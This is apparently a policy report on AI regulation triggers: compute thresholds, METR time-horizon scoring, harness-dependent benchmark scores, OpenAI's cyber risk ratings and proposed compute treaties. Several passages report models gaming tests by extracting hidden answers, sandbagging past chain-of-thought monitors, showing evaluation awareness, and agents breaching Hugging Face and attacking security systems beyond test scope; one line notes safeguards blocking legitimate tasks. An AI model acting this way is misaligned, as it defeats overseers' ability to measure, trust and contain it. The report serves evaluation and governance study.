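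Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be gradual, and thought them unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. But within about a year, developers achieved a tenfold saving, which is one full order of magnitude. Heim and Koessler had also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower than current models seemed to require, to allow for unknown improvements of this kind. Applying that buffer to 10²⁶ gives the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which GPT-5 probably exceeds, but which is still too high to cover DeepSeek's models.

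Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, argued that new dangers would probably appear first in models above the threshold, because the frontier models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the strict version of this claim. The evidence fits a looser version much better, in which new capabilities first appear in models with a lot of compute, since even the efficient leaders of 2025 were mostly trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The argument therefore works for a threshold well below the largest models, with light duties attached, but is much less convincing for one at 10²⁶.

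### The growing number of models above each threshold

The burden of a low threshold grows every year as more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number above each threshold rising faster every year. Epoch AI's forecast for 10²⁶ is broadly similar.

If the median is right, about half of the models above the EU's threshold in 2028 will have been trained with more than ten times the compute it specifies. Many of the rest will be far behind the frontier, and regulators will have to process them all. Both forecasts depend on training runs continuing to grow, and the reasoning models of 2025 showed that developers sometimes prefer smaller runs. A slowdown would reduce false alarms but not misses, because developers would then be getting new capabilities from methods that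 a compute count barely captures.

Efficiency gains therefore give a regulator a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs now produce dangerous models, and a reason to raise it, because small developers can now build models that used to require a large company. No single threshold resolves this dilemma, which Heim and Koessler recognised.

### Who can know the count

Anyone can calculate V3's total because DeepSeek published the figures. Most leading developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimated the ranges in the table below for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and OpenAI's video generator, Sora Turbo, and gives each model's total a one-in-five chance of falling outside its range.

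| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Probably not | No |
| Sora Turbo | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Unclear | Probably not |
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Probably | Probably not |

According to Epoch AI, the compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from remarks suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores. That method is reasonable for a rough guess, but it assumes the usual relationship between compute and capability, so its results can't be used as evidence that compute tracks capability. It would also badly overestimate the compute used to train an efficient model like R1.

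No independent compute estimates for the closed models of 2026 seem precise enough to show which side of a threshold a nearby model falls on. The claim that outsiders can verify compute is therefore true mainly of the cloud company that rents out the processors. Even that company sees only how long its chips ran, and it can't easily tell a final training run from experiments. When a developer uses its own data centres, no cloud company can check its compute.

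The final training run also accounts for a shrinking share of the compute used to develop models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A rule based on a company's research spending would have reflected that growth, but the compute count for GPT-5 would have been lower than for GPT-4.5.

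Regulators can require disclosure, but the EU's duty to notify depends on the developer's own estimate that its model is above the threshold.

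## Models that capability tests could not place cleanly

A capability trigger avoids disputes over which operations to count, but it needs a test result that people can agree on. In 2026, test results for each of two leading OpenAI models varied enough to put the same model in different safety levels.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of tasks

METR, the non-profit that advised Anthropic on its first policy, sums up a model's ability in one number, the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people two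 hours in ten minutes.

METR gets the number by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, because recent models complete nearly all the short ones.

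In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first released only to selected partners. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

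| How METR scores the cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Above 8 hours? | Above 40 hours? | Above 160 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three columns show hypothetical thresholds of a working day, a working week and four working weeks. With a 40-hour threshold, the model's level depends only on how METR treats the cheating. A stricter standard that required the developer to rule out the ability would put the model in the higher level under all three scoring methods, because even the lowest interval reaches 40 hours.

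The results differ so much because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that most affect the curve. If METR counts those attempts as successes, the model has too few failures on long tasks to locate the limit of its ability, and the estimate rises far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If METR excludes them, it has no data for several of the long tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

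None of the scorings is clearly right. A model that took a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it without the shortcut, so 11.3 hours is probably too low. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. For a trigger based on hacking ability, though, breaking into the test environment is part of the skill the tester wants to measure.

METR considered none of its three numbers robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest level for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be correct.

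Time horizon estimates can be uncertain even without cheating. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The human times are also uncertain, since METR had to estimate them for tasks that no person completed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results and found that plausible errors in the human times could move any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Time horizons are therefore much better for tracking progress than for deciding whether one model is above a threshold.

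### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Test results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the new model.

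The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness.

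A safety threshold at 80% would put Astra in a different level depending on the harness. The higher score seems right for setting the level, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the software that gets the most out of it. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with a Standard-harness score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

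A regulator would therefore have to specify the harness along with the threshold. If it had set the threshold using Standard scores, a change of software could put an old model over it. But a regulator that fixed the harness permanently would miss abilities that later software brings out.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's score makes it AGI. Even a score of 99.9% would not show whether Astra meets a trigger worded in terms of AGI, such as the Future of Life Institute's trigger for ASL-4.

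### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI defines High in cybersecurity as the ability to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws (zero-days), or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

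- find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level too. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. The company had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. This doubt alone led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and to start monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

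Over the next few weeks OpenAI looked for firmer evidence, which *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

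Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

This is strong evidence, because a model can't memorise a flaw that nobody has found. But the definition requires "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI gave results for only a few. It had to judge how far those results would carry over to systems such as power grids or banks, and another company with the same results could have stayed at "cannot rule out". OpenAI had commercial reasons to stay at the lower level, since the higher one meant delays and expensive safeguards, though calling a model critically dangerous also advertises its capabilities.

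OpenAI released Astra despite the model's Critical rating because the company decided that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. On 3 September it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The main restriction was on advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI opened first to a small group of testers and planned to extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

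Independent results have since supported OpenAI's decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run costing $168. A good test can clearly separate a High model from a Critical one when the gap is that wide. But Zero Energy is now of little use for separating stronger models, except by how fast and cheaply they succeed.

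### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Cybersecurity skills are easier to test, because a tester can let a model attack a real program and see whether the attack works. For biological weapons, developers mostly rely on written tests, on which the best models already outperform experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this test performance translates into practical skill.

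The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

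Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

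Part of the problem is that the tasks were much harder than the team had planned for. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

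This is a poor match for the models' written scores. The gap arose partly because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and partly because 40% of users never uploaded a photograph. Novices also can't spot a bad answer as easily as the specialists who write benchmark questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

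The trial included Claude Opus 4, which had raised scores about 2.5-fold in Anthropic's own study of written bioweapon plans. The laboratory results suggest that a practical benefit that large is unlikely for novices, but they don't quite exclude it. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, the mid-2025 models would stay at the lower safety level. If the developer has to rule out the danger, as Anthropic did, the trial is too small to justify returning them to that level.

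A written test is therefore a reasonable warning of danger but weak proof of it. The trial does not prove that the models are safe, though. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors and users are getting better at working with them. It also covered only novices, and trained scientists may get much more out of the same model. Developers had replaced the models in the trial by the time the results came out in February 2026, so such a study is too slow to use in deciding whether a new model can go on sale.

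### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is an example of weak elicitation, a problem OpenAI had already run into with its previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under the official harness, then tripled its score when the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two existing features of OpenAI's software. If testers can miss a gain that large from existing features, they can also miss gains that would take real effort to find. AISI accordingly describes its hacking results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

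Better tools and more time can reduce this error, but it's harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what the company's alignment tests can show.

A model that detects that it is being tested could try harder, cheat to get a higher score, or do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging is the dangerous case for a capability trigger. Developers look for it mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought.

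Astra did this mostly when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it hides abilities of its own accord. But a low score from a model like Astra is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a clean chain of thought no longer guarantees an honest attempt. The problem seems to be growing. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and greater skill at evading monitoring in some tests. The same model did slightly worse on some biology tests. thezvi wonders whether it was sandbagging, which the scores can't rule out, though there is no other evidence for it.

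METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since training could have taught that model to hide them.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Besides coming late, a capability test can cause harm. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents were supposed to attack only the targets in the test.

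OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. But developers remove a model's safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities, since an attacker might get around them. A model with unknown abilities then runs without the protections it would need if those abilities turned out to be dangerous, and a safety level that applies only after the test can't prevent harm during it.

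Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation to check how it would behave in a simulated version. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement two days later, gave a figure of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model might also avoid attacking because it recognises the test, and OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

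After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until late August while it secured its training environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the breach and the first findings about Astra as two signs that development and testing have themselves become risky. One sensible lesson is to handle a model during a test as if it had already reached the level the test checks for. OpenAI has moved in this direction and planned to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

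### Earlier tests, outside testers, precaution and margins

Testing during training reduces the problem of late results by shortening the period in which nobody knows a model's level, but it doesn't eliminate that period. OpenAI's tests of Astra produced a warning 27 days before the launch, which left time to add safeguards. The company now also requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests before most of its staff can use them. But OpenAI was already using Astra internally when the warning came, and it stopped some of that work as part of its response.

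Outside testers can check whether a developer has judged its own model too generously, but their access depends on the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

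METR got much deeper access at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying internal data. Anthropic had stated in August that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, which includes AI making two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

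The threshold of two is inside both ranges, so even 11 weeks of unusual access couldn't establish which side of it Anthropic was on. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have already crossed it. Anthropic made its statement two months before METR made its estimate, and both could have been right at the time. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing.

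METR's estimate also applies mainly to work that is easy to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which METR published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold for "AI progress" as a whole could therefore be further away than a count of solved coding problems suggests. However, tests that need human judges are slower and less consistent, so they are harder to use as a trigger.

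If better tests can't settle the matter, a developer can assign the higher level while it remains in doubt. OpenAI did so with Astra in August, having earlier begun planning as though each new model could reach High. This precaution works well for an ambiguous result if the developer can sustain the safeguards that the higher level requires. But as models get harder to measure, there will be more dangers that developers can't rule out. If they put every new model in the top level, the levels will no longer distinguish the models that need the most protection.

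With a safety margin, a developer can clear a model without measuring it exactly. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that both it and further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose serious risks from automated research or from models copying themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and found that it was one of those small improvements.

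How long such a finding stays valid depends on how far the model is from the danger line and how fast models are improving. Suppose the line is a time horizon of 160 hours and horizons double every four months. Even at the top of the estimated range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, just under six hours, a successor would take about 19 months to reach the line. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the top of the range is 40 hours when METR counts cheating as failure, which leaves eight months. If METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the range extends to 11,400 hours, which leaves no margin.

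## Compute as a ceiling: the 2025 risk tiers and a proposed treaty

Test results like those for GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor basis for a ban, because a developer can cite whichever scoring would permit its model. Two proposals from 2025 base their bans on compute instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), released in February, replaced the institute's 2023 table with five risk tiers and kept a compute trigger only for the highest tier, whose systems would be banned. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would limit training compute to a thousandth of the institute's threshold.

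### Tiers that count three properties

The institute treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a system's tier is the number of these in which it is strong. A system has strong autonomy if it can do many-step tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

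| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties is strong | None | None |
| 1 | One is strong | None | Pass safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the system |
| 2 | Two are strong | Register with the national authority | Get those authorities to approve a calculation that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
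| 3 | All three are strong | Get the national authority's approval for a safety and security plan | Get those authorities to certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than any person at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it scores one and belongs in Tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because, although it could answer questions, write text and help with simple code, it was inaccurate and reasoned badly. OpenAI's o3 is just as general and can answer doctoral-level science questions, which puts it in Tier 2.

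The count gives odd results for some harmless systems. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. Those two properties would put MuZero in Tier 2 with o3, and DeepMind would have to register it and calculate its risk of causing major harm. In the 2023 table, a chess program was the standard example of a model whose developer had no duties.

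### What changed when compute left the middle tiers

In 2023, 10²⁶ FLOP was enough to put a model at ASL-3. Under the new tiers, a model trained with five times as much could be in any tier from 0 to 3. This fixes the problem of the harmless video generator. If trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would probably be in Tier 1 at most, because the institute names image generators as systems without strong generality. Its developer would then face audits but no risk calculation.

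But Tiers 2 and 3 impose duties before training, when there is no model to test, so the developer can no longer find out its duties in advance and has to guess. The institute still gives no rule for a model that turns out stronger than expected.

Developers above 10²⁷ FLOP still face an effective ban, because the new rules replace the requirement for a formal proof, which nobody could write, with one for an international agreement that doesn't exist. Tier 3 now requires a formal proof, but the proof no longer has to cover alignment with human values. The institute expects AI systems to become able to write programs together with proofs of their correctness. Until they can, Tier 3 is also close to a ban, and it probably includes the leading AI agents of 2026.

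### Why Aguirre caps speed as well as training

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, gave his reasons for the caps a month later in *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that governments must prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and that such a prohibition needs precise definitions and practical checks. Powerful general systems have many grey areas, so he thinks governments should manage them through safety standards and liability law. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that probably wouldn't stop AGI unless it was quite low.

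A limit on training alone would let a developer run a permitted model on an enormous number of chips. Aguirre argues that the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute in use as well as in training, and he would limit both. His speed limit applies to a whole system of connected models and software. It is based on the compute used for each new output in a series, divided by the time since the previous one, so it shouldn't combine a company's separate conversations with its customers.

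The speed limit is high. A model with a trillion active parameters uses roughly 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could produce 50 million tokens a second. That is equivalent to half a million copies of the model working together, each writing 100 tokens a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors running at their rated speed.

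Aguirre set the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP because, as of March 2025, nobody had used that much compute to train a system. He accepts that a larger or smaller number might be justified as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. He doesn't derive the speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but a cluster running at that speed would reach the training cap in just under four months. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached a hundredth of either cap. If outsiders' guesses about Claude Mythos Preview are right, developers have since reached the training cap.

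Aguirre also counts more operations than the EU does. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he includes every computation that could have changed a model's output, back to the point where a person made or significantly changed the input. A small model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil from a 10²⁶ FLOP parent therefore counts as 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the EU leaves out the parent's compute.

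Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in compute counts could create loopholes. Aguirre's rule closes the distillation loophole but still has a weakness, because it leaves out trial models that a person decided to discard.

### Enforcing the caps through the chips

Aguirre wants the chips to enforce the caps. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, which would let a "governor" control it remotely. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chip. It could license a fixed amount of computation at a time and withhold the next licence, or restrict which other chips a chip can connect to. It could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away, because light can't make a longer round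 trip in that time.

He proposes four steps:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Within about a year, it requires them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires large clusters to get regular permission from a governor.
3. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency.
4. The chips report directly to the agency, which can adjust the caps.

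Only a few companies design and make the relevant chips, so Aguirre thinks the scheme would intrude little on anyone else. He admits that the system would cover smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, perhaps eventually single processors, and that better algorithms could make compute largely irrelevant as a measure. He presents the caps as a way to gain time.

### The proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of AI that people can't control. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under an agreement led by the US and China. Their draft sets these limits:

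| What the limit applies to | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those limits | More than 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| A cluster of chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | The owner must keep it at a declared, monitored site |

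Governments would have 120 days to locate and register their clusters. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. The training limits are far stricter than Aguirre's, and the limit for new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues kept these limits in a version they presented at a 2026 conference.

They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to be a little below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, but their example, DeepSeek-V3, used over three times as much. They wanted a wide buffer in case algorithms improved, and thought setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

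The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. The paper assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed, which means 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These figures are right for a chip rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident.

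The agreement's technical head could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it. This process is much faster than the joint resolution Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require, and it leaves each country with a veto.

### Why rivals would rather count chips

The draft defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can safely test for that, so the draft assumes that anyone who develops AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they want to stop a dangerous system before it exists, and nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

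Distrust between governments makes a capability trigger harder still. Suppose the US and China agreed to ban models above a certain level of hacking ability. Each would have to open its best models to the other's testers, and could accuse the other of training a model to fail. The NSA keeps its threshold secret even from American developers, so it would hardly explain it to Chinese inspectors. Inspectors who count chips don't have to agree about what any model can do. The number of chips at a site gives them an upper limit on its computation:

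maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds

Arms control treaties have used countable limits for the same reason. In 1922 the main naval powers limited the tonnage of their warships, and in 1974 the US and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that a number prevents disputes over how to interpret words. They admit that the precedents show only that governments can agree to such rules, which may not work. Several countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the purpose of the proposed treaty.

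The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also bases its case for checking compute on the fact that compute is measurable and controlled by a few companies. But inspectors can only count the chips they know about. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Under their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. The treaty therefore depends heavily on sales records, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and tracking every new chip from the factory.

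Aguirre thinks existing chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls, but Scher and colleagues expect secure controls to take two to five years to develop, and point out that an owner could decline to install new firmware. They want inspectors on site from the start, and want both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run in writing.

Inspectors also have to distinguish training from the everyday use of a finished model. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* that a FLOP limit on training is arguably harder to verify than a rule that chips may only run approved models. But the approved-models rule would stop all training, while a FLOP limit would let some continue.

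### Why the treaty also restricts research

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks by two-thirds each year. After two years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about two, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

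Sudden advances worry them more, because they come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different method might need so little compute that monitoring under the treaty couldn't detect it.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes chips harder to monitor. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

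The treaty is weakest in how it handles algorithmic progress. Compute is useful to regulate because rival inspectors can count it, but they can't count ideas, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. Aguirre avoids this problem by lowering the cap as algorithms improve, which works only while the permitted amount of compute is still large enough to monitor.

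### How accurate the count could be

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) studied how to account for a whole company's compute. They want to slow AI progress by making companies move chips from research to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to making its AI more capable, and a slowdown cuts this to 20%.

The company would log each job's owner, chip type, running time, code and data, and convert different chips into a common unit such as H100-hours. It would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Every two weeks or so it would publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked.

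Sampling is good at exposing large or persistent cheating, provided the auditor can recognise a disguised project when it appears in a sample. If a company disguised a tenth of the compute in that class, a sample of 30 would include at least one disguised project about 96% of the time. If it disguised a hundredth, the chance would be only 26%, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one.

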